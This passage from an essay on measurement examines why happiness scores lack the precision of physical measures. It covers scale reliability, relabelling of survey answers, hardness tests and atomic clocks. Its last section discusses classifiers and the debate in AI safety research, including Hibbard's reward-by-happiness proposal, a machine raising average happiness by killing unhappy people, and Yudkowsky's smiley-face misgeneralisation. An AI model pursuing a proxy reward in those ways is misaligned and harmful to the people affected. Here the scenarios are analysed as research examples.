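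A reliability of about 0.7 leaves a lot of doubt about any one person. In *The Measure Matters*, more than 4,600 people gave ladder scores with an average of 7.13 and a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, was about 4. If the reliability is 0.7, then 30 per cent of that variance, or 1.2, is error. The standard error of one person's score is the square root of this:

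2 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.1 points.

Someone who answers 7 might therefore have a "true" score anywhere from about 5 to 9, at roughly 95 per cent confidence. When we compare two people, the difference includes the errors in both answers, so its standard error is √2 × 1.1, or about 1.6 points. If one person answers 6 and the other 8, we cannot be sure that the second is more satisfied.

Groups are much easier to compare than individuals. The average of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard error of 2/√1,000, or about 0.06 points, so researchers can detect small differences between the employed and the unemployed. But if French people tend to describe equally good lives less positively than Americans do, a larger French sample will not remove the bias.

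Answers to different questions about satisfaction are closely related. The ladder and the single life satisfaction question correlate about 0.75, which is as high as one could expect from two questions with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.74. Kapteyn and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found that satisfaction, good feelings and bad feelings formed three separate groups. People can have plenty of good and bad feelings on the same day, so bad feelings are not simply the absence of good ones. This complicates hedonism, which needs a common unit to subtract one from the other.

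The groups were not entirely stable, though. Answers formed two groups when respondents rated 15 feelings on a seven-point scale, but three when they had five options or only yes and no. The question "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" mostly grouped with the satisfaction questions, although it asks about feelings. Kapteyn and colleagues suspect that some people answered it in a similar way to the question just before it, which was about life satisfaction.

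### What the ladder brings to mind

A ladder is a common image of social rank, so it may affect what people think about when they judge their lives. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving each of 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question. The first was the standard ladder. The second omitted the ladder but kept the words "bottom" and "top", and the third omitted those as well. In the last two, the top of the scale stood for the happiest or the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. Participants then described in their own words how they had interpreted the scale, and software counted the words related to power and money.

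When people described the top of the standard ladder, 17.3 per cent of the words they used were about power or money. The share fell to about 11 per cent in the version without the ladder and 7 per cent in the version without "bottom" and "top". In the version about harmony it was about 5 per cent, and people wrote more about relationships and peace of mind.

Nilsson and colleagues also asked which level people would prefer. The average answer was 8.4 with the standard ladder and 8.9 without the ladder. Answers below 10 are odd, because 10 is defined as the best possible life for the respondent. Some respondents may have imagined the top as a life of riches and not wanted it.

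So the ladder's wording seems to introduce something irrelevant to life satisfaction, though the experiment does not show how much this affects the scores. Most of the words people used had nothing to do with power or money, and people may not have been thinking of what they wrote about the top of the ladder when they chose their own step. Ladder scores were more closely related to people's sense of their own social status (a coefficient of 0.54) than scores on the version without a ladder were (0.43), but with standard errors of 0.05 on each figure, that difference could easily be due to chance. It could also be partly because the status question used a ladder too. The gap between the standard ladder and the happiness version, at 0.31, is more convincing.

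The result may help explain the findings about income. If the ladder makes people think of wealth, richer people will place themselves higher on it for that reason alone. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nilsson and colleagues also cite evidence that life satisfaction in general is more closely related to income than feelings are.

### Relabelling the answers

Even if everyone understood the question in the same way, there would be a problem with averaging the answers. Many surveys offer three options, "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers score them 1, 2 and 3. This treats the two steps between the answers as equal, although, as with Ann and Ben's weekend, any numbers in the same order would fit equally well. Imagine two towns:

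| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | Average, scored 1, 2, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Southtown | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 1.90 |

Southtown is happier on the usual scoring, but Northtown is happier if "very happy" is only half a step above "pretty happy", even though no one has changed their answer. The ranking can reverse because Southtown has more people at both ends. A larger upper step gives more weight to its extra 20 per cent at the top, and a larger lower step gives more weight to its extra 15 per cent at the bottom. The towns tie when the lower step is 20/15, or one and a third times, as large as the upper one.

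If Southtown had more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, its average score would be higher however we scored the three answers. But Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that even this would not be enough to show that Southtown was happier on average, because people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. Northtown's "pretty happy" people might nearly all be close to "very happy", while Southtown's might be close to "not too happy". They conclude that, without assumptions about the happiness underlying the answers, the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness are "unlikely to ever be satisfied".

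Researchers usually fill in what the answers leave out by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, then estimating the curve's average and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that comparing the averages this way works only if the two spreads are exactly equal. Suppose one group has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the first group seems happier. Now replace every person's happiness *h* by e^*h*, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The average of e^*h* for a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* is e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2), which is e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 for the first group and e^0.605 ≈ 1.83 for the second. The second group now has the higher average, because it has more people far out at the top, where the scale is stretched most. When the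 less happy group has the narrower spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead.

Bond and Lang applied their test to nine prominent areas of happiness research, and none passed. The empirical companion to their article, also titled *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists the nine, which include comparisons between countries, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the idea that happiness dips in middle age. Another is the Easterlin paradox, which is that average happiness in a country does not rise as the country grows richer. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes (2022)* points out that Bond and Lang assume everyone converts happiness into answers in the same way. This assumption made the test easier to pass, since one person's 6 may be another's 7.

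### Medians, and how far one has to stretch

Researchers could compare medians instead of averages. The median person is the one in the middle when everyone is ranked by happiness, and relabelling the scale does not change who that is. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes (2019)* develops a method of this kind. It avoids Bond and Lang's reversals, but a median can stay the same when the average rises. For example, a programme that made the unhappiest tenth of a town less miserable would not change the town's median. Medians are also very coarse when a survey offers only three answers. The median person is "pretty happy" in both Northtown and Southtown, so separating them still requires assumptions about how happiness varies among people who give that answer.

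A more ambitious reply is that reversals are possible but rarely plausible. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines the Easterlin paradox in the United States as an example, using survey answers from 1973 to 2006. As income per head grew, the share of "very happy" people fell, and the share of "not too happy" people fell about half as fast. If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are scored 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It rose instead if "very happy" is scored below 2.47, which means that the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" must be more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even when Kaiser and Vendrik scored "very happy" no higher than "pretty happy", the increase was not statistically significant. So on their method, no scoring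 of the three answers overturns the paradox, though the original decline was not significant either.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) rates how uneven any relabelling of the scale is, from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where a single step takes up the whole scale. With three answers, the rating is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum. Reversing the order of Northtown and Southtown takes a relabelling rated about 0.14, and changing the direction of the American trend takes one rated about 0.36.

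To find out which ratings are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to score their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The respondents then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that people would not just leave them evenly spaced. After corrections for inattention and lack of effort, the average rating was 0.17. About a third of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had ratings above 0.5. In another test, people scored their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, and the rating was about 0.14.

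By this standard, the reversal of my two imaginary towns is entirely plausible. The American reversal requires about twice the average unevenness, which does not quite rule it out, especially since Kaiser and Vendrik think people use three-option scales less evenly than longer ones.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change direction under some relabelling, but only about 25 per cent could under a realistically uneven one. Most of these estimates were for background variables that the papers hardly discuss. Realistic relabelling reversed almost none of the statistically significant findings that the papers' conclusions relied on.

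The sizes of effects were much less reliable than their directions. Suppose losing a job typically moves people from 5 to 3, and a large pay rise moves them from 7 to 8. How much extra pay would make up for losing a job then depends on how large the steps between 3 and 5 are compared with the step from 7 to 8. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such trade-offs between unemployment and income could change substantially under quite mild relabelling. This matters to governments that want to use happiness data to compare policies, because they need to know which policy does more good per pound, and they can't work that out from the direction of each effect alone.

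The evidence on how people use scales also has a weakness. The slider test shows how people space numbers along a line, but someone who knows that 4 is halfway between 3 and 5 may space the sliders evenly regardless of how their feelings are spaced. The height test compares answers with a physical quantity, but it applies to happiness only if people use both scales in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite some evidence that people's use of scales is a stable trait. They also mention Liu and Netzer's proposal to use response times. People tend to answer faster when they are far from the border between two options, so response times give some indication of where they fall within a category.

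### Do the numbers predict what people do?

Arbitrary answers about feelings should not predict behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. They checked whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital by the next.

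In nine of the twelve combinations of country and outcome, a single satisfaction score predicted the outcome slightly better than a set of facts about income, employment, education, family and so on. Many of the margins were tiny. For separations in Australia, for example, satisfaction accounted for 19.3 per cent of the variation and the other facts for 19.1 per cent, and both figures include the contribution of age and of stable differences between people. Still, it is impressive that one number predicted about as well as so many facts. The result also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared people only with themselves in other years, so it does not depend on two people meaning the same thing by a score of 6.

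The chance of leaving fell fairly evenly with each extra point of satisfaction, which Kaiser and Oswald take as a sign that people have something like a reliable scale for their feelings. To conclude that the points are equally spaced, we would need to know that the chance of leaving rises evenly with dissatisfaction itself, and we don't. People might put up with a bad job until they become very unhappy and then leave suddenly, in which case an even relationship with the scores would mean that the points are unevenly spaced. The study is therefore good evidence that the scores contain information, but weaker evidence that they form an interval scale.

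### Is happiness a quantity?

Everyone in the argument about relabelling assumes that there are real distances between levels of happiness, which a set of labels may represent correctly or incorrectly. The psychologist Joel Michell questions whether attributes like happiness are quantities at all. Some attributes have only an order. A captain ranks above a lieutenant and a major ranks above a captain, but it makes no sense to ask whether the two steps are equal, so any numbers that preserve the order of the ranks are as good as any others.

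A quantity has parts that add up. We can check this for length by laying two rods end to end and comparing them with a third, but we can't combine two experiences of happiness this way. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* hypothesizes that emotions are continuous quantities with this additive structure. It starts from the fact that people describe themselves as a little happy or extremely sad, and can notice a feeling grow and fade. This is good evidence that the intensities of a feeling can be ordered, but it doesn't show that the differences between them add up.

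Moods can't be laid end to end as rods can, but researchers can test whether mood is a quantity by asking people to compare changes in it. Suppose a woman says that her mood improved more from Monday to Tuesday this week than last week, and also more from Tuesday to Wednesday. If her mood is a quantity, it must also have improved more from Monday to Wednesday this week than last. If people's answers often broke this rule, and not just through carelessness, no set of numbers could represent the differences between their moods. If their answers nearly always followed it, the assumption that mood is a quantity would be much more plausible.

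*Values in Psychometrics* argues that psychologists prefer quantities partly for moral reasons, because saying that people differ only in degree denies that some are an inferior kind of creature. The motive is admirable, but it has no bearing on whether happiness is a quantity.

Temperature was once in a similar position, when people had only thermoscopes. A critic in 1700 who said that warmth was not a quantity would have been wrong. But temperature turned out to be a single quantity, and happiness may not be. If good feelings, bad feelings and satisfaction vary separately, each could be a quantity and there might still be no total amount of happiness. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would show exactly how happy a person was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a device might be impossible even in principle, because there may be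 no single amount for it to display.

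## Why do such measures not reach the precision of physical ones?

Some abstract concepts are exact and some physical properties are hard to specify, so abstractness does not explain why measures of "cat" and "happiness" are less precise than those of length and temperature.

### Prime numbers and the hardness of steel

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Nobody can see or touch one, yet the definition determines whether any given number is prime. For example, 91 is not prime because it is 7 × 13. Many people think it looks prime, but anyone who still disagrees after seeing the factors has made a mistake. Mathematicians once disagreed about whether 1 is prime. They now exclude it, mainly because including it would complicate the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. The definition is exact even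 though they settled this case for convenience.

Hardness is physical, but engineers have no single scale for it. They press an indenter into a metal and measure the dent, as Low, Germak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes*. The Brinell test uses a ball and divides the force by the surface area of the dent. The Vickers test does much the same with a diamond pyramid. The Rockwell test measures depth instead. The machine presses lightly, then heavily, then lightly again, and the result depends on how much deeper the indenter sits during the second light press than during the first. On the Rockwell C scale, which engineers use for hard steel, the result is 100 minus one point for each 0.002 mm of extra depth.

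These three tests do not measure a single property, because each combines permanent deformation, deformation that springs back, and slow creep under the load in its own way. The standards organisation ASTM warns in *Standard Hardness Conversion Tables for Metals* (2019) that conversion between the scales is only approximate, and that metals vary too much for anyone to state confidence limits. ISO's *Metallic materials — Conversion of hardness values* (2013) reports that extensive investigations found no conversion that works for all materials, however carefully people did the tests.

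Laboratories that use the same test can agree much more closely, but only if they follow very detailed instructions. Low and colleagues describe how a working group of national laboratories studied the effect of each detail, such as how fast the force rises over its last fifth. The balls used in the test also change shape under load, and someone suggested keeping a large stockpile to serve as the definition. Even then, the result is only ordinal. Low, Gettings and colleagues add in *Rockwell Hardness* that there is no independent way to measure Rockwell hardness. The procedure defines the quantity, which is very close to what Bridgman had in mind.

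Hardness therefore has much in common with happiness, although it is a physical property of metals. The difference in precision is a matter of degree, and something other than abstractness must explain it.

### A missing law

One explanation is that no exact law connects happiness, or being a cat, to anything else. In *Problems of widely-defined measurement*, Finkelstein (2008) argues that the value of a measurable concept depends on how many relations it has with other variables. Temperature has many, including its effects on the speed of sound and on electrical noise. Finkelstein gives hardness as an example of a physical property without an adequate theory, since nothing relates the scratch, penetration and rebound tests to one another.

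When an exact law relates two quantities, measuring one precisely gives a precise value for the other. The square of the speed of sound in a simple gas is proportional to temperature, so measuring the speed to one part in a million gives the temperature to two parts in a million. A correlation allows much less precise estimates. If two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, knowing a person's score on one multiplies the spread of likely scores on the other by √(1 − *r*²). The ladder and the single question about life satisfaction have a correlation of about 0.75, so the spread shrinks only to 66 per cent of its original size. Shrinking it to a thousandth would require a correlation of about 0.9999995.

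Cats are harder to classify precisely than gold. The number of protons in an atom fixes its chemistry, whereas a striped tail only makes it more likely that a Scottish cat has mostly wildcat ancestry.

This explanation seems right but incomplete. A law is not always enough for precise measurement, as the poor measurements of Newton's *G* show, and it is not always necessary. The price of a bag of apples is exact to the penny, although economists have no exact laws of prices, because the shop sets the price rather than discovering it. The explanation also doesn't say why we have no law for happiness. Perhaps nobody has found it yet, or perhaps "happiness" covers too many different things to obey one.

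### Many properties under one name

Suppose the artist from the previous section scores 9 out of 10 for satisfaction with her life and 3 for her feelings. If happiness is a weighted average of the two, with a weight *w* on satisfaction, her score is

9*w* + 3(1 − *w*).

With equal weights she scores 6, and with a weight of 0.8 on satisfaction she scores 7.8. The change in score equals the change in weight times the gap between the two parts, which here is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points. Better questionnaires would not reduce this difference, because it is definitional uncertainty. If she had scored 7 on both parts, though, the weights would make no difference.

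A concept that summarises several properties can still be precise if those properties vary together. This fits the evidence about cats very well. "Wildcat" causes most trouble in the Scottish Highlands, where, because of interbreeding, a cat's coat no longer reliably matches the rest of its genome, and the label depends on whether the conservationist looks at the coat or the genome. It also fits hardness, since ASTM calls conversions between hardness scales approximate because the tests measure different combinations of properties.

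This explanation seems to account for more than any of the others. It also implies that the problem will be worst wherever properties that usually occur together do not.

The everyday idea of happiness covers several properties, which makes it hard to measure precisely, but this difficulty may not be permanent. The everyday idea of hotness also covered several properties. On a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal conducts heat away from the hand faster. A bath can hold more heat than a cup of tea and still be cooler. Physicists separated temperature, heat and conductivity and learned to measure each of them. Psychologists have started to make similar distinctions by separating satisfaction from good and bad feelings. However, people still want to know how happy someone is overall, while hardly anyone misses an overall measure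 of hotness.

### Many physical forms, many purposes

Philosophers call a property *multiply realisable* if very different physical arrangements can have it. Two equally happy people may have quite different brain activity, and an octopus, if it can be happy, has a nervous system very unlike ours. So happiness is probably not just the amount of some chemical in one part of the brain. Cats vary physically too, since almost no two have the same genome, and Putnam's robots would be a more extreme case.

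Temperature is also multiply realisable, meaning that it can take different physical forms, just as five pounds can be a note, a pile of coins or an entry in a bank's computer. It depends on the energy of moving atoms in a simple gas and mostly on their vibration in a solid, and even radiation in an otherwise empty box can have a temperature. These differences cause no problem because all the forms follow the same law: when two things at the same temperature touch, no net heat flows between them. Multiple realisability therefore explains a lack of precision only where the different forms have no such effect in common, and even there the lack of a shared law is most of the explanation.

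The boundary of a concept may also depend on what people want it for, as the cut-offs for Scottish wildcats did. A doctor screening for depression needs a scale that separates people near the bottom, while a government comparing policies needs one whose scores it can average.

But purposes also influence physical definitions. According to Low and colleagues, the national laboratories were inclined to define hardness tests in the most stable way possible, which would have put some steps outside the limits used by industry, where quick tests are wanted. After a vigorous debate, the laboratories chose the most stable values within industry's limits. The resulting definition is a compromise but still precise, as is the 20 °C reference temperature for length. Different purposes make a concept imprecise only if they call for different definitions and people still use one word for all of them. This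 happens only occasionally with "cat" but more often with "happiness", because the doctor and the government may be interested in different states of mind.

### Value judgements

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are *essentially contested*. People who argue about whether a country is really a democracy, for example, often disagree about which features of democracy matter most, and they cannot settle that with a dictionary. "Happiness" seems to be such a concept when calling a life happy means that it went well, as the case of Genghis Khan shows.

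The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls a statement such as "unemployment lowers well-being" a *mixed claim*, because it is about causes but one of its terms presupposes a judgement about what is good for people. In her view, research on well-being can still be more than opinion, because researchers can state that judgement openly and let the people it concerns challenge it. They may also need different measures for a child and for someone looking after a sick relative, since doing well means something different for each.

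Finkelstein makes a related point about utility, the degree to which an outcome satisfies a decision maker's objectives. A utility score shows the value that whoever wrote the criterion assigns to the outcome, not how valuable the outcome is.

Value judgments explain only some of the difficulty with happiness, and almost none of the difficulty with "cat". Classifying a Highland cat as a hybrid because it fails the genetic test does not imply that it is better or worse, although the decision to spend money on wildcats does involve values. Happiness researchers can avoid most of the argument about the good life by asking only how anxious someone felt yesterday, but the answers were among the least stable that Kapteyn and colleagues recorded, probably not only because feelings change.

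### People who know about the measurement

Finkelstein points out that people, unlike rods, know they are being measured and may behave differently under apparently identical conditions. The philosopher Ian Hacking described *looping effects*, in which people learn how others classify them and change as a result, so that the classification no longer fits them. For instance, someone diagnosed with depression may start to notice and describe moods they did not mention before.

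People can also change how they use a scale. If average happiness scores stay level while a country grows richer, people may be no happier, or they may now expect more of a life before rating it 7. Researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

Measuring often changes physical things as well. A thermometer at 20 °C cools the cup of tea it goes into. If the tea is equivalent to 200 g of water at 60 °C and the thermometer to 2 g, both end up at

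(200 × 60 + 2 × 20) / 202 ≈ 59.6 °C.

The reading is 0.4 degrees too low, and anyone who knows the two weights can correct it. Measurement also affects people, but nobody has an equation for how much.

Classifying cats can affect them even though they are unaware of it. When Scottish field teams neuter the obvious hybrids, fewer intermediate cats are born, and the term "wildcat" becomes slightly easier to apply. AI systems can also change between measurements. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) notes that further training may alter a system in ways that nobody can directly observe, so two different results don't necessarily mean that the test is unreliable.

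### How far do the methods disagree?

Clocks are the best case for comparison. *International atomic clock comparison achieving 5×10⁻¹⁸ uncertainty* (2026) describes a test between two ytterbium clocks, one in Britain and one in Germany, connected by 2,220 km of optical fibre. The two laboratories built their clocks independently, with traps of different shapes and different ways of cancelling the disturbance from the laser. From nearly 13 days of data, the researchers found that the frequencies differed by 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸, with an uncertainty of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. Most of that uncertainty came from the difference in gravity between the two sites, which they knew only to the equivalent of about 3 cm of height. The specialists on time had said in 2025 that this kind of comparison was still missing.

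The agreement is not quite independent, because both laboratories used the same figure for how strongly ytterbium responds to heat radiation. An error in that figure would mostly cancel out and go unnoticed. Other clocks agree less well. Aeppli, Arthur-Dworschack and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2×10⁻¹⁸*, compared three types of clock in Colorado. The ratios involving strontium had changed by about one part in 10¹⁶ since a similar comparison in 2021, or 14 times the combined uncertainty. They have not found the cause, but they think the earlier measurement is more likely at fault.

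Valve Magazine's *Conversion of Hardness* gives an example in which a Brinell hardness of 240 converts to either 240 or 251 on the Vickers scale, depending on which ASTM table one uses.

| What people measure | The two methods | How far they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a clock | Ytterbium clocks in Britain and Germany | About 1 part in 10¹⁸, well within the uncertainty |
| Hardness of a metal | Brinell and Vickers tests | Vickers value of 240 or 251 for the same Brinell reading, a gap of about 4.5 per cent |
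| Whether a cat is a wildcat | Coat score and genetic test | Different labels for 22 of 130 cats, or 17 per cent |
| Satisfaction with life | Ladder and single question | Correlation of about 0.75 |

The order of the rows is probably right, but the figures in the last column are not on a single scale. For example, 4.5 per cent has no fixed meaning for hardness, because the scales are ordinal. In an example from ISO, a drop from 300 to 270 on the Vickers scale corresponds to 4.1 Rockwell points, but a rise from 300 to 330 corresponds to only 3.6. The figure of 17 per cent depends on which cats the researchers studied, and might have been close to zero if they had studied only pets from Edinburgh. The correlation would be higher in a sample with more very satisfied and very dissatisfied people. If the answers to both questions had the same average and a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale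 from 0 to 10, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that a person's two answers typically differ by about 1.4 points.

The methods also differ in how independent they are. The clocks use the same transition in the same kind of atom, so they ought to agree exactly. The hardness tests define different quantities, so their disagreement isn't an error. Two Vickers machines would agree much better. The two satisfaction scores come from the same people answering similar questions, which probably overstates the agreement in that row.

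### Is psychology where thermometry was in 1750?

*On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space* (2023) frames the main dispute as whether measuring people's pleasure is impossible in principle or the relevant sciences are just underdeveloped. Temperature, too, was once measured only on an ordinal scale.

The history of temperature measurement encourages people who think psychology is at an early stage. Good mercury thermometers existed by 1750, but nobody had shown that equal steps on the glass meant equal differences in temperature. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, who worked on heat around 1760, with changing this. Sherry argues that this history is a better model for thinking about mental attributes than the formal theories of measurement that psychologists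 usually argue about. Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, also see parallels between temperature and psychological measurement. If they are right, a happiness scale may be like one of those early thermometers, useful and fairly consistent but not yet connected to a theory.

Reading is probably a better candidate than happiness for the next success. It is one of the main examples, along with length and temperature, that Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) use in *Measurement Across the Sciences*, which looks for conditions that measurement should meet in any field. Many reading tests use a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which the chance that a reader with ability *b* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly is

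1 / (1 + e^−(*b* − *d*)).

A reader whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and a reader one unit better has a 73 per cent chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on any question. So a reader who is one unit better than another on easy questions should also be one unit better on hard ones. Researchers can check this, much as Regnault checked whether his thermometers agreed. They can also partly predict a passage's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, which is a small start on a theory.

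Michell objects that the distances between readers in this model come entirely from their inconsistency. If every reader succeeded on all questions below a certain level and failed on all those above it, the results would show the order of the readers but not how far apart they were. By contrast, a thermometer without errors would still show how far apart two temperatures were. More generally, Michell argues that psychologists have taken it for granted that the attributes they study are quantities, when they should test this as a hypothesis.

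Uher goes further, arguing that the conditions that made physical measurement work are missing. In *Statistics is not measurement* (2025), she says that a measurement needs an unbroken chain of documented steps from the property to the number, and another from the number to a known reference quantity such as the kilogram. Metrologists can build these chains because physical relations, such as voltage equals current times resistance, hold in the same way every time. Psychologists study people, who develop and change, and must rely on words, which people interpret differently, to learn about their experiences. The resulting scores have no units. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* adds that no one in psychology has ever successfully measured anything by the basic method of counting units.

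Uher compares psychological scores to the price of apples. A shopkeeper learns something about the apples by weighing them, but their price also depends on supply, demand and tariffs. She accepts that scores can have predictive power, but objects to treating them as amounts of something inside a person.

Part of this argument is about the word "measurement". Stevens would have called a happiness score a measurement and Uher would not, and no experiment can decide between them. But the definition affects what researchers can conclude from a score. In a foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences*, Robert Mislevy, who works on educational tests, warns against using a weak definition to justify calling numbers measurements and then a strong one to interpret them. A researcher who defends a scale as only a rule for assigning numbers should not then claim that one policy produces twice as much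 happiness as another.

Uher seems right about the present facts, since nobody has a unit of happiness. It is less clear that the missing conditions must stay missing, because thermometer makers in 1750 did not have most of the laws either. But they did have some advantages over psychologists. Anyone could make ice water, and it was always at very nearly the same temperature, whereas psychologists know of no situation that makes everyone equally happy. Two objects left touching each other come to the same temperature, so their temperatures can be compared without words, and nothing similar happens between two people's moods. Experimenters could also heat and cool things at will, whereas Finkelstein observes that economists, for example, generally cannot disturb a whole economy just to measure it.

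Comparing psychology with temperature measurement selects a successful case. Engineers have tested hardness for more than a century, with calibrated machines and specimens they can control, and still have no single scale. Anyone who says that psychology is at an early stage needs a reason to expect its measures to develop as those of temperature did, rather than as those of hardness did.

### What evidence would help?

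For "cat", much of the evidence is already in, since testing far more genetic markers left nearly all the Highland hybrids in between.

One useful test of two happiness measures is whether they agree as closely as their reliabilities allow. The ladder and the single satisfaction question do, so nearly all of their disagreement could be noise. The two measures of courtesy from 1934 agreed far less than their reliabilities allowed, which suggests that they mostly measured different things.

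Passing that test supports the optimists less than it seems to, because the two questions are so similar. The evidence would be much stronger if questionnaires, ratings by friends, reports by phone and response times all passed the same test. If they kept falling well short even as each method improved, the sceptics would have a strong case that there is no single thing to measure.

Another test is whether people's comparisons of changes in mood add up in the way described in the previous section. If they consistently did, Michell's doubt would be much weaker, at least for mood. If they often didn't, even when people answered carefully, a more sensitive questionnaire would not help. The optimists' case would also be stronger if a theory of happiness began to predict the sizes of effects in new groups of people, and if researchers' successive corrections became smaller, as Thomson and Joule's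 did. Evidence that a correction worked out for one generation or country kept failing in the next would support the sceptics.

The answers may also differ between attributes. Measures of reading ability, or of the intensity of a particular pain, could become much more precise while measures of overall happiness did not. Psychologists would then have several good scales but no agreed way to combine them.

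## Can a machine learn a concept from examples when no one can define it?

People who cannot define "cat" can still point to cats, and that is enough to train a computer program to recognise them. The program, called a *classifier*, uses many adjustable weights to turn the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out random, so the scores are meaningless at first. During training, the program scores photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat", then adjusts each weight slightly to bring its scores closer to the labels. After enough of these adjustments, it usually gives high scores to photographs of cats that were not used in training.

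A trained classifier is an operational definition. If the threshold is 0.5, any image that scores above 0.5 is a "cat", so the classifier gives an answer for every image, including ones people would hesitate over. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the definition stricter, much as raising the cut-off for coat scores from 14 to 19 did for Scottish wildcats. The classifier also resembles a prototype in Hampton's sense, except that nobody chooses the features or their weights, and the features are often hard to interpret.

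As with other operational definitions, we still have to ask whether the classifier gives high scores to the things people mean by the word. In AI safety, the debate about this began with the concept of happiness.

### Teaching a machine to recognise smiles

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines far more intelligent than people to treat people well. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving such machines values rather than laws, because laws are always ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as a source of reward. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system comes to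 repeat behaviour that earned it a reward.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever needs her most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether such a machine, if it were powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. His essay *Magical Categories* explains why he thought labelled examples would not prevent this.

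He began with a story about the US Army, whose original source he had never found. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

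In his general argument, Yudkowsky counts the concepts that fit a set of examples. If an image has two pixels, each either black or white, there are 2² = 4 possible images. A concept includes or excludes each image, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible concepts. If someone labels three of the four images, two concepts still fit all the labels, one that includes the fourth image and one that excludes it.

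A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 pixels high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. If a concept is any set of these images, there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labelled example rules out half of the concepts that remain, but exactly half of those left will include any given unlabelled image. Learning from examples is possible only because every learning method favours some concepts over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this preference the method's *inductive bias*.

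In the case of smiles, the training data might contain smiling people, frowning people and cats, but no tiny molecular pictures. At least two concepts fit:

| | Smiling people | Frowning people | Cats | Tiny smiling pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the training data | Yes | No | No | Not included |
| The concept Hibbard wants | Yes | No | No | No |
| Another concept that fits | Yes | No | No | Yes |

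The labels do not favour the second row over the third. Yudkowsky thought that people fail to notice this choice because their own purposes determine it. Someone who wants a machine to make people happy sees at once that a molecular smiley face does not count, but someone sorting paintings would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint. He added that new technology creates cases that old examples don't cover. Photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone with severe brain damage, because ancient Greece had no life support.

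The count is correct, and it shows that the examples alone do not determine the concept. But it does not mean a machine will probably learn the wrong one, because no learning method treats all the concepts alike. Nearly all of the 2^(2^65,536) concepts are random lists of images with no pattern, which a classifier would never learn. Whether a machine learns the right concept depends on its inductive bias and on how varied the examples are.

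### Hibbard's rejoinder

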